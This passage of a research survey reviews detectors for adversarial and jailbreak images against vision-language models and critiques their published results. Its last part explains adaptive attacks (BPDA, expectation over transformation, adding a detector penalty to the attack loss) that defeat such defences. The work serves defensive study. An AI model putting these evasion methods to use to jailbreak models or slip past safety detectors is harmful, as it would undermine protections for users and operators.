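Here *s*ᵢ is the picture's score for prompt *i*, *A*ᵢⱼ is positive when prompts *i* and *j* are close in meaning and zero otherwise, and the sum covers every pair of prompts. A picture that matches a prompt about dogs but not one about puppies would raise *E*. The last two numbers measure how much the picture's embedding and scores change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. A small neural network combines all 43 numbers into one suspicion score.

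Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained this network on clean and adversarial images from CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, using three CLIP-style models. Most of the attacks had a budget of about 8/255 or 10/255, and all were designed to make the model misclassify an image. When the detector was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on, its AUROC was above 0.95 in 41 of 45 tests and never below 0.91. When it was trained only on PGD, its AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.998 against four other attacks, one of which moved pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

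A much simpler detector, which uses only CLIP's confidence in its chosen category, beat the trained detector in six of the 15 Tiny-ImageNet tests with known attacks. But it was unreliable. Against one attack on STL-10, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.98 for the trained detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the effect of adding groups of features one at a time. With only the statistics for the seven groups and their spread, the detector caught 74% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the comparison with slightly altered copies raised this to 88%, the largest gain from any single addition, and using all 43 numbers raised it to 93%. Zhang and colleagues' test also relies on comparing an image with altered copies, so the idea was useful on a CLIP encoder even though their test did badly on LLaVA, which also uses CLIP. The two tests differed in the attack,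 the alterations and possibly the part of the embedding they compared.

Like GeoDetect, this detector still needs to be tested on a chatbot. An attack that makes CLIP mistake a ship for a frog has to change how well the picture matches general prompts. But an attack can make a chatbot optimistic about a stock chart without making CLIP mistake the chart for something else, so the prompt scores might look normal.

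### Watching attention during an irrelevant question

Other detectors use signals from inside the language model, and researchers have tested them on models that write answers. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ask the model an unrelated question about the picture, such as "Is there a clock?" They ignore the answer and examine the model's attention, the weights it applies to earlier tokens when it generates the next word.

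The 7-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP represents each picture as 32 tokens, and its language model has 32 layers. For each layer and each picture token, PIP records the highest attention weight as the model produces its first word, which gives 1,024 numbers. On clean pictures, yes-or-no questions produced more regular patterns than other questions, and attacks visibly disrupted these patterns. Two of the 1,024 numbers were enough to classify 88% of pictures correctly.

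The full detector is a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained it on 5,000 COCO photos and adversarial versions of them, made with an untargeted PGD attack and a budget of 8/255. The table shows how many new adversarial images the detector caught at different budgets, without retraining.

| Perturbation budget | Adversarial pictures caught |
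|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38% |
| 4/255 | 83% |
| 8/255 | 97% |
| 16/255 | 99% |

The low figure at 2/255 matters because perturbations that small can be harmful. In Fu and colleagues' tests, an untargeted attack with that budget ruined LLaVA-1.5's captions. InstructBLIP may be less sensitive, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues don't say how often their attacks succeeded at each budget.

The detector generalised well to unfamiliar attacks. It detected 98% of images made with a different optimisation method and every image from an attack that targeted only the vision encoder. It also detected all 200 images in Attack-Bard, a set that other researchers had made to fool commercial chatbots without access to the chatbots' weights.

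Results from Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the detector wrongly flags more clean pictures when they are of an unfamiliar kind. On ImageNet photos, it flagged 100 of 1,000 clean pictures whatever the attack. On COCO photos, the kind it had trained on, it flagged about 10 of 1,000 in all but one test. The exception has exactly the same figures as a row of the ImageNet results, so it may be a copying error. Zhang, Xie and colleagues instead attribute the false positive rate of about 10% to differences between the attacks in training and testing. But a false positive is a mistake about a clean picture, so changing the attack can't affect the rate if the detector and the clean pictures stay the same.

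Each model needs its own detector, because the number of layers and the patterns of attention differ between models. PIP caught between 92% and 98% of attacks at 8/255 on several versions of InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. Both models condense a picture into 32 tokens, whereas LLaVA uses 576, so we can't tell from these results whether PIP would work on LLaVA.

### One direction in the model's hidden states

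*Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes NEARSIDE, a detector that, unlike PIP, needs no extra question for each picture. It uses the hidden state that the language model's final layer computes anyway for the last token of the user's input, just before the model starts its answer. This vector reflects both the picture and the question.

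To train NEARSIDE, the researchers give the model the same request twice, once with a clean picture and once with an adversarial version. They subtract the first hidden state from the second and average the differences over all pairs:

*d* = average( *h*(adversarial) − *h*(clean) )

The vector *d* is the "attacking direction", along which attacks tend to push the model. To check a new input, NEARSIDE measures how far its hidden state *h* lies in that direction and compares the result with a threshold *t*:

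flag the input if *h* · *d* / ‖*d*‖ > *t*

The threshold is halfway between the average clean score and the average adversarial score in the training data.

Huang and colleagues also built RADAR, a collection of 4,000 samples for training and testing such detectors, half for LLaVA and half for MiniGPT-4. Each sample pairs a clean COCO picture with an adversarial version made using PGD with a budget of 32/255. They kept only successful attacks, where two automatic judges agreed that the model's answer was harmless with the clean picture and harmful with the adversarial one. Both pictures in a pair come with the same text, so a detector can't use the wording of the request to tell them apart.

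NEARSIDE was trained on 500 pairs for each model. The table shows its results on three test sets of 500 pairs, each with harmful text from a different source. The training text also came from the first source, HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about chatbot answers. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Model | Source of harmful text | Adversarial pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
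|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HH-RLHF | 78.2% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA | Derogatory sentences | 88.4% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA | Harm-Data | 43.0% | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | HH-RLHF | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Derogatory sentences | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Harm-Data | 100% | 0% |

On Harm-Data, a set of harmful requests, NEARSIDE caught every attack on MiniGPT-4 but fewer than half of those on LLaVA. Huang and colleagues blame the threshold, and they are probably right, because clean and adversarial inputs had clearly different scores on LLaVA, but both sets of scores had shifted from their training values. Lowering the threshold to −13 would have caught 87.6% of the attacks. However, they found that value by looking at the test results, and an operator facing a new kind of attack would have no such results to adjust the threshold with.

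Larger perturbations were easier to detect, as with PIP. On LLaVA, with the derogatory sentences, NEARSIDE caught 70% of attacks when the perturbation was limited to 16/255, 89% at 64/255 and 98% with no limit. The last result is encouraging for detecting jailbreaks, where the attacker doesn't need to hide the changes. Each test used only 100 adversarial pictures.

Huang and colleagues also tried using one model's attacking direction to protect another, so that an operator would not have to create attacks for every new model. They used 5,000 clean pictures with questions to learn a linear transformation between the two models' hidden states. LLaVA's direction then classified 78% to 97% of MiniGPT-4's inputs correctly, and MiniGPT-4's direction classified 64% to 75% of LLaVA's, compared with 50% for guessing.

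They first compressed the hidden states to 2,048 dimensions, and report that results remain high with only 256. This is true for detecting attacks on MiniGPT-4, where accuracy was at least 83%. In the other direction, on LLaVA with the derogatory sentences, the detector caught every attack but its overall accuracy was only 51%, so it must have flagged nearly every clean image too.

All these tests paired pictures with text from collections of harmful material. NEARSIDE could often separate a successful jailbreak from a failed one, but the tests do not show how it would score an ordinary question about a holiday photo or an adversarial picture that inserts an advertisement. Huang and colleagues describe NEARSIDE as intended for the kinds of attack they examined.

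### Detecting jailbreaks without examples of them

Most of the trained detectors above learn from adversarial pictures, so an operator has to guess which attacks to include. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this guesswork in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* by training their two-stage detector, Learning to Detect, only on ordinary safe and unsafe requests.

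In the first stage, a simple classifier at each layer of the language model estimates how unsafe the input is from that layer's hidden state. Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe requests, each with a matching generated picture. Each new input gets a list of "unsafe" scores, one for each layer where the classifier is reliable.

The second stage trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to rebuild it, on the lists from 320 safe requests. The autoencoder should rebuild similar lists accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector flags any input with a large rebuilding error. The idea is that a jailbreak may get the model to answer while its intermediate layers still register the request as unsafe. In Liang and colleagues' plots, the scores of attacked requests lay between those of safe and openly unsafe ones.

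The detector was tested on 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, and on CogVLM, another open chatbot. The five attacks included Qi and colleagues' optimised jailbreak pictures and UMK, which optimises both a picture and text placed before the request. When the safe questions came from SEED-Bench, the detector's average AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models. With harder ones from MM-Vet2, it was between 0.97 and 0.98. Against Qi and colleagues' attack alone, it was still at least 0.99.

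Earlier detectors that also used internal signals were much less consistent. Against Qi and colleagues' attack, HiddenDetect, which uses safety-related patterns in hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.99 on LLaVA but only 0.74 on Qwen2.5-VL. GradSafe, which uses gradients, had 0.77 on LLaVA and 0.99 on Qwen2.5-VL. Against UMK on LLaVA, GradSafe's AUROC was 0.06, meaning it almost always rated attacked inputs as safer than safe ones.

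Learning to Detect reports near-perfect scores, but they don't show that its detector recognises adversarial images. Every attacked input in the tests carried a harmful request, while every safe input was an ordinary question from a different collection. The detector could have separated the two groups by the request alone, and its first stage learned to do that. A fairer test of image detection would pair clean and adversarial pictures with the same question, as RADAR does.

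The results with MM-Vet2 also suggest that the type of question affects the score. On LLaVA, the average rebuilding error was 0.01 for attack-free questions from SEED-Bench and 0.11 for those from MM-Vet2. The second figure exceeds the 0.075 threshold that Liang and colleagues recommend for LLaVA, so false alarms could be common with harder questions.

This may not matter much for jailbreaks, since an operator wants to stop harmful requests whether or not the picture is adversarial. It matters more when the attack targets the user. If a user asks whether a stock chart looks promising, the request is harmless, and an instruction hidden in the image to answer optimistically may not register as unsafe at any layer. Among the detectors described here, only the comparison with altered copies has been tested on pictures of that kind, and it performed worst on LLaVA.

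## Can the model's answer reveal the attack?

Zini and colleagues altered a picture of a military tank so that a model described it as an ambulance. Anyone who compares that answer with the picture can see the mistake, and several detectors automate the comparison. These detectors classify more than 90% of pictures correctly in some tests, but most of those tests use attacks that make a model describe the wrong scene. The detectors would probably do much worse when the description stays accurate and only its slant changes, though no one seems to have tested this directly.

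### Redrawing the picture from its caption

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, check a caption by drawing a picture from it. The chatbot's model first describes the incoming picture. An image generator, usually a version of Stable Diffusion, then draws a new picture from that description alone. An image encoder turns both pictures into embeddings, and MirrorCheck flags the incoming picture if

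cos( *I*(*x*), *I*(*G*(*t*)) ) < τ

Here *x* is the incoming picture, *t* its caption, *G* the generator, *I* the encoder and τ the threshold. Given a correct caption of the tank, the generator should produce another tank, perhaps from a different angle, but given the false caption it produces an ambulance.

It would be simpler to use CLIP to compare the picture directly with its caption. Fares and colleagues tried this, and it classified only 51% to 62% of pictures correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They argue that models like CLIP treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. A more basic problem may be that some attacks push the picture's embedding towards the false description, so the two match by CLIP's measure. Vashagh and Razavi-Far likewise warn that a perturbation can leave the similarity between picture and text looking plausible.

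MirrorCheck can fail in the same way if it relies on a single encoder. In one test on UniDiffuser, a model that can write captions, the CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder gave attacked pictures an average similarity of 0.81 to their redrawn versions, compared with 0.75 for clean pictures. MirrorCheck classified only 37% of pictures correctly with this encoder, compared with 87% to 92% with four others. The attacker had probably optimised the pictures against ViT-B/32, so this encoder represented both the attacked picture and the redrawn one as the false scene. Averaging the similarity over several encoders reduces this risk.

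A randomised version of the detector randomly picks the generator from a small collection and between one and ten encoders, and adds a little noise to each encoder's weights before every check. The randomness is meant to hinder an attacker who knows about the detector.

Fares and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the share of attacks caught minus the share of clean pictures flagged. They recommend choosing it again for each generator and encoder, and an operator would need examples of attacks to do so.

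### Comparing the picture with the question

*Defending Jailbreak Attack in VLMs via Cross-modality Information Detector* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes CIDER, a defence that doesn't use the model's answer. CIDER compares the picture with the user's request, so it can refuse before the model writes anything. Xu and colleagues designed it for jailbreaks, reasoning that optimising a picture to draw out harmful answers brings its embedding closer to those of harmful requests.

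They checked this with 40 harmful requests, five clean photos and five of Qi and colleagues' jailbreak pictures. Almost every request was more similar to the jailbreak pictures than to the clean photos. But similarity varied so much between requests that no single cut-off separated the jailbreak pictures from the clean photos.

CIDER therefore measures how the similarity changes when a diffusion model cleans the picture. The diffusion model runs for 350 steps, and CIDER computes a new embedding after every 50. It flags the picture if, for any of these embeddings,

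cos(*E*request, *E*original) − cos(*E*request, *E*denoised) > τ

Denoising should make a jailbreak picture less similar to the request by removing some of its harmful content, which a clean photo doesn't have. Xu and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 95% of clean photos passed when paired with harmful requests.

CIDER caught 79.7% of 800 inputs that paired a harmful request with one of Qi and colleagues' pictures, and 93.9% of another 800 made with ImgJP, a similar attack. When the chatbots refused every flagged input, the rate of harmful answers fell from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4 and from 60% to zero on LLaVA-1.5, so none of the pictures that CIDER missed led to a harmful answer from LLaVA-1.5.

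However, CIDER also lowered the models' scores on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary questions about pictures, by about 30%. Xu and colleagues blame the policy of refusing whenever CIDER flags a picture. Their method of setting the threshold may also contribute. A harmful request usually has nothing to do with a clean photo, so denoising the photo should barely change the similarity between the two. An ordinary question is about the picture, and denoising can blur the part it refers to. The similarity could then drop as it does for an attack.

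### Asking again with altered copies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind self-interpreting images, base *JailGuard* on the idea that attacks are fragile. Their software makes several altered copies of the input, for example by rotating the picture, and asks the model the same question about each. If the answers differ too much, it flags the input.

To measure disagreement, JailGuard turns each answer into an embedding and computes the similarity between every pair, as Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, explain. Each answer then has a row of similarities to all the answers. Dividing the row by its total gives a distribution *Q*, and JailGuard compares the distributions of answers *i* and *j* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

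*D*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) log( *Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*) )

Suppose two answers mention a dog and a third mentions a fire hydrant. The dog answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the hydrant answer. Their rows are (1, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, 1, 0.2), and the divergence between them is only about 0.005. The hydrant answer's row is (0.2, 0.2, 1), and the divergence between the first dog answer and the hydrant answer is about 0.85. A single large divergence is enough to flag the input.

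In its developers' tests, JailGuard classified 82.9% of image inputs correctly. These tests presumably used MiniGPT-4, since GPT-3.5, the other model the developers attacked, reads only text. Reducing the number of copies from eight to four made little difference.

Xu and colleagues found much more variation across models when they compared JailGuard with CIDER. JailGuard caught 94% of jailbreak inputs on OpenAI's GPT-4V, 78% on Qwen-VL, 70% on MiniGPT-4, 40% on LLaVA-1.5 and 32% on InstructBLIP. They attribute this to JailGuard's dependence on the model's training to refuse. If altering the picture breaks the jailbreak, a well-trained model refuses, and its refusal differs from the harmful answer. A poorly trained model complies every time, so its answers are similar. This is plausible but doesn't fit all their results. They call InstructBLIP poorly aligned when explaining its 32%, but later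 list it among the models with strong safety alignment.

SmoothVLM, which Jiachen Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses disagreement between the model's answers to choose one. It hides random parts of the picture in each of several copies, has a language model compare the answers they produce, and returns a random answer from the majority.

VALD combines several of these ideas. It first compares the picture's embedding with those of ten altered copies and lets the picture through if they are similar enough. Otherwise it collects an answer for each copy and applies JailGuard's divergence test. If the answers disagree, a larger language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, merges them into one caption without receiving the picture. It keeps details that recur and drops those that appear only once or twice.

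Kadvil and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 COCO photos. The table shows how similar the resulting captions were to human-written ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. MF-ii steers the vision encoder towards a chosen scene. M-Attack was designed for closed models and uses cropping in its optimisation.

| Model | Attack | No defence | SmoothVLM | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.723 |
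| LLaVA-1.5 | MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.716 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-VL | None | 0.723 | 0.702 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-VL | MF-ii | 0.534 | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-VL | M-Attack | 0.484 | 0.668 | 0.689 |

SmoothVLM recovered between 70% and 91% of the lost score in these tests, and VALD recovered more. As a detector, VALD passed 93% to 96% of clean photos and caught at least 91% of attacked ones on every model. A similar check, comparing an image's embedding with those of altered copies, hardly worked on LLaVA when Zhang and colleagues tried it on their self-interpreting images. The versions of LLaVA differ, but the difference in attacks probably explains more of the gap. MF-ii moves the picture's embedding towards a different scene, whereas a self-interpreting image keeps its own subject.

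A majority vote fails when the model makes the same mistake on most of the copies. With cropped copies only, VALD scored 0.359 against M-Attack on LLaVA-1.5, no better than with no defence. Kadvil and colleagues also describe a heavily altered photo of two motorcycles. The model reported a third motorcycle for most of the copies, so the merged caption had three.

*PDA* (2026) rewords the question several ways, breaks each version into smaller questions and combines the answers, leaving the image unchanged. This helps if the attack works only with certain wordings. A self-interpreting image would be a harder case, because it works with many different questions.

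### How the methods compare

Fares and colleagues compared MirrorCheck with the other methods on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked pictures for each test. The table gives the percentage of pictures correctly classified as clean or attacked. DPS also asks the model again, using cropped copies of the picture. AttackVLM tries to make the model describe a scene the attacker chose, and its stronger version also uses the model's answers. Attack-Bard and Attack-MMFM only try to make the answer wrong.

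| Model | Attack | MirrorCheck | Randomised MirrorCheck | CIDER | JailGuard | SmoothVLM | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM | 96 | 95 | 84 | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, stronger | 98 | 98 | 80 | 83 | 83 | 85 |
| BLIP | AttackVLM | 90 | 93 | 81 | 79 | 77 | 81 |
| BLIP | AttackVLM, stronger | 89 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 81 | 84 |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM | 93 | 94 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 86 |
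| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, stronger | 92 | 99 | 77 | 80 | 78 | 83 |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | 98 | 95 | 87 | 89 | 87 | 95 |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM | 79 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 86 |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM, stronger | 85 | 92 | 79 | 81 | 74 | 82 |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 82 | 85 | 83 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 81 | 81 | 84 | 87 | 84 | 86 |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM | 66 | 67 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 85 |

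Randomised MirrorCheck classified 90% to 99% of pictures correctly on the first four models. In the last three rows, it tied with three rivals on LLaVA, came last on OpenFlamingo, and classified 67% correctly on MiniGPT-4, where CIDER and JailGuard reached 85%. These results contradict Fares and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperforms the others.

The randomised version's lead may also be exaggerated. Fares and colleagues tested it with 15 combinations of noise level and number of encoders, and in ten of the twelve rows of this comparison, its figure equals the best of the 15 results. An operator would have to choose one combination in advance and could get a lower figure. On LLaVA, for instance, the results ranged from 73% to 85%.

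The comparison may also understate how well the rival defences work. CIDER checks for harmful requests, which captioning attacks don't involve. SmoothVLM wasn't built to flag images, and Fares and colleagues adapted both it and JailGuard themselves for this test.

The MirrorCheck paper doesn't explain the method's poor result on MiniGPT-4. Even clean pictures resembled their redrawn versions less with MiniGPT-4 than with BLIP, with an average similarity of 0.65 compared with 0.74 when UniDiffuser redrew them. The three models at the bottom of the table answered questions, while most of the others wrote captions. A correct answer can leave out most of the picture, which gives the generator little to draw from. But Img2Prompt also answered questions, and MirrorCheck did well on it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

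For jailbreaks, the broadest comparison is in *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested CIDER and JailGuard, but not MirrorCheck or SmoothVLM, with 200 harmful requests on six open models from the LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL families. The chatbot refused whenever a detector flagged the input. The comparison isn't independent of CIDER, because Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang worked on both papers. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer, averaged over the six models.

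| Attack | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 16/255 | 36.5 | 24.1 | 4.3 |
| Qi and colleagues, 64/255 | 36.6 | 26.5 | 12.0 |
| Qi and colleagues, no limit | 39.8 | 25.9 | 2.8 |
| ImgJP | 42.1 | 20.8 | 2.7 |
| AttackVLM | 38.1 | 19.6 | not tested |

CIDER stopped most of the attacks, and JailGuard stopped half or fewer. These results are hard to judge without the false-alarm rates, because a detector that refused every input would get a perfect score of zero in this table. CIDER cut LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet from 0.31 to 0.19, which is consistent with the loss that Xu and colleagues had already found.

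JailGuard did worse on the larger MiniGPT-4 than the averages suggest. It lowered the success rate of Qi and colleagues' attack at 64/255 only from 44% to 43%, while the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 0.20 to 0.05. JailGuard seems to have flagged ordinary questions more readily than jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues rotated the pictures by up to 180 degrees, the method that had worked best in JailGuard's original tests. Rotation makes it harder to read a sign or tell left from right, so the model's answers to many ordinary questions would disagree across the rotated copies. On LLaVA-1.5, the detector barely affected the score on ordinary questions, which fell from 0.31 to 0.29, but it also stopped few attacks. *JailGuard* recommends tuning the settings for each model.

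JailGuard looks much better in Fares and colleagues' comparison, partly because the attacks there change what the model says is in the picture. When altering a copy breaks such an attack, the model correctly reports a tank for that copy but still reports an ambulance for copies where the attack survives, so the answers disagree. But a jailbroken model may give a similar harmful answer to every copy, however each one was altered.

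### When the answer fits the picture

Fares and colleagues assume that an adversarial image makes the model's text deviate from what the image shows, which they call "the primary objective of the attack". They extend the argument to attackers who know about MirrorCheck. These attackers need a large change in meaning to get the caption they want but a small one to escape detection, and they usually can't achieve both.

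The answer can reveal an attack that makes the model call a tank an ambulance, but may not reveal one that makes it optimistic about a stock chart, because an optimistic answer can still describe the chart correctly. Self-interpreting images steer answers in this way, and nearly all the answers about them stay relevant to the original picture. The share was 96% on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA and 98% on InstructBLIP, compared with 98%, 100% and 100% respectively for clean pictures. A perfect relevance test would therefore flag only 2% to 4% of answers about attacked pictures, and up to 2% of answers about clean ones.

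Zhang and colleagues also asked each model whether a short label of what the original picture showed still described the attacked version. LLaVA answered yes for 96% of attacked pictures and 100% of clean ones, and MiniGPT-4 for 67% and 69%. The gap was wider on InstructBLIP, at 83% for attacked pictures and 93% for clean ones, so a few of its attacked pictures may have lost some content.

They didn't run MirrorCheck or any other detector that uses the answer, so we can only infer how well these would work. MirrorCheck would probably draw a stock chart from either the optimistic answer or the neutral one, and the two charts would resemble the original about equally. Some attackers' aims may be easier to detect. For example, an answer in Spanish could confuse a generator trained mainly on English captions. CIDER has even less evidence to use, because a user who asks about a chart hasn't made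 a harmful request.

An attack that affects only some questions could also get past a caption check. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) make adversarial pictures that protect privacy. Models refuse over 90% of harmful questions about them but still answer over 90% of legitimate ones correctly. A caption request would normally count as legitimate, so a detector that relies on one would probably get an accurate description and find nothing wrong. An attacker might use the same method to block or distort answers to a few chosen questions.

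MirrorCheck could redraw the picture from the chatbot's answer to the user instead of a separate caption, but that would create false alarms. For example, "Yes, it opens at nine" may be a good answer to a question about a photo of a shop door, but no image generator could reconstruct the door from it.

Asking again with altered copies of the image is more promising for these attacks, because detection only requires the answers to disagree with one another. If the attacker's image makes the model insert a link and compression breaks the attack, the link will appear in the first answer but not in the others, and even a simple text search would find the difference. A change of tone is harder to detect. JailGuard compares embeddings of whole answers, and two answers about the same chart may have similar embeddings even if one is more cheerful. The model's answers about a clean chart also vary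 in tone.

Whether the answers disagree depends on how the copies are altered. JPEG compression removed most of the positive slant from MiniGPT-4's answers, so the model should usually answer more neutrally for compressed copies than for the original. Gaussian noise seemed to strengthen the slant. If so, a majority vote over noisy copies would tend to produce the slanted answer.

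## What happens when the attacker knows about the defence?

On image classifiers, most test-time defences have failed once researchers designed attacks with the defence in mind. In one test, a classifier protected by JPEG compression was 66% accurate against an attacker who ignored the compression, but only 5% accurate against one who allowed for it. Researchers have run far fewer of these adaptive attacks on vision-language models. Some of those results look better for the defences, but the tests were small, briefly described or not fully adaptive.

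### How an attack can allow for a defence

Projected gradient descent (PGD) calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. If *g* is a defence such as a JPEG compressor and *f* is the model behind it, the defended model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the chain rule of calculus gives

gradient at *x* = (slope of *g* at *x*) × (gradient of the loss at *g*(*x*))

JPEG's rounding makes the slope of *g* zero almost everywhere. With a step of 99, for example, coefficients of 44, 45 and 46 all round to 0. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though a larger change to the picture would affect the answer.

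The attacker can get round this by using the slope of a smooth function that behaves much like *g*, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The program still passes every candidate picture through the real compressor, so the attacker sees how the defended model would respond. It uses the substitute only to decide which way to change the pixels. As Räber and colleagues explain, the simplest substitute returns the picture unchanged, which is a fair approximation because a compressed photo looks much like the original. An attacker who wants a closer match can train a neural network to imitate the defence.

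Added noise has a usable slope, but every random draw gives a different gradient, and a perturbation that works with one draw may fail with the next. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation that works on average:

minimise over δ: (1/*n*) Σⱼ *L*( *f*(*x* + δ + *r*ⱼ) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are separate draws of noise, and the loss *L* is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT). The random error in the averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of *n*, so averaging 100 draws cuts the error to a tenth but takes 100 times as much computation. EOT also works against random cropping, random rotation or a randomly chosen JPEG quality.

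To get past a detector, the attacker adds its suspicion score to the quantity that PGD minimises:

minimise over δ: *L*answer(*x* + δ) + λ · *L*detector(*x* + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The number λ sets the balance between fooling the model and passing the detector. If it is too low, the detector flags the picture, and if it is too high, the picture passes the detector but no longer fools the model. A fair test has to count the pictures that do both. If 60% of the pictures fool the model and 60% pass the detector, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

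### Gradient masking

Sometimes a defence stops PGD without removing the weakness that PGD exploits. Harmful perturbations still exist within the budget, but the gradients no longer point towards them. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a useless defence look excellent in a test that relies on gradients. It can be caused by rounding, randomness, or a long chain of computations whose gradients become extremely small or extremely large.

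Many defences for image classifiers looked strong until someone attacked them properly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten published detectors they tested by changing the loss that the attack minimised. In *JPEG-Resistant Adversarial Images*, published the same year, Richard Shin and Dawn Song replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation so that gradients could pass through the compressor. They also combined the gradients for several quality settings, since an attacker may not know which one the operator uses.

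Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the paper that introduced BPDA. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence commonly tried adaptive attacks on it themselves, but these tests could miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences whose developers had attempted such tests, and got past all of them. They concluded mainly that no standard attack is enough, because each defence needs an attack built around its particular weak point. A developer whose adaptive attack fails can't tell from the accuracy figure alone whether the defence is good or the attack was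 poorly designed.

### Compression against attackers who allow for it

In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues ran this kind of test on JPEG and several learned compressors, which use neural networks to shrink and rebuild a picture. One of them, CRDR, has a realism setting that controls how closely its rebuilt pictures resemble natural ones. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photos that ResNet50 classified correctly under untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps. For JPEG, the last column uses a smooth version like Shin and Song's.

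| Defence | No attack | Attacker ignores defence | Unchanged picture as substitute | Trained substitute | Defence's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 44.7 | 24.0 | 11.8 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 39.4 | 29.0 | 16.3 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 35.9 |

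With JPEG compression, the classifier kept 93% of its accuracy against an attacker who ignored the compression, but only 7% against the best adaptive attack. Even attacks that used the crudest substitute for the compression step removed most of the protection. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 did worse, with 0.9% accuracy with JPEG.

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. An attacker with its exact gradients achieved nothing, while one who didn't know about the defence cut accuracy by 30 points. More knowledge shouldn't make an attack weaker, so the gradients must have been misleading. Räber and colleagues confirmed this on 5,000 photos. They ran the attack for 400 steps with a budget of 16/255, which was enough to defeat every other compressor in that test, but accuracy with Hyperprior stayed at 77.8%. When they replaced the gradients with random numbers, accuracy was almost the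 same, at 76.6%. Using the trained substitute reduced accuracy to 1% with a budget of 4/255.

Masking also explains much of the apparent benefit of compressing a picture several times, which the same group had earlier found promising. Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker calculated gradients through fewer rounds of compression than the defence applied.

CRDR at high realism was the most robust of the compressors in the table. Räber and colleagues argue that masking doesn't explain this, because the 400-step attack at 16/255 reduced its accuracy to 1.3%, so its gradients do lead to harmful perturbations. They also measured how irregularly the loss changes as the picture changes, since irregular changes are hard for PGD to follow. The loss was about equally irregular for the low-realism and high-realism versions, so extra masking can't be the reason that realism helps.

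The argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out some gradient masking in both versions. The loss was about six times as irregular with CRDR as without it. Slightly misleading gradients could make the attack inefficient at small budgets but still let it succeed at large ones. At 16/255, the trained substitute sometimes worked better for the attack than CRDR's own gradients, which Räber and colleagues themselves take as a sign of masking.

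The number of attack steps also matters. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy behind high-realism CRDR was 36.1% after ten steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. A ten-step test thus gave almost twice the accuracy of a 400-step test, making the defence look stronger than it was. The levelling off suggests that more steps would change little, though a better-designed attack might lower accuracy further.

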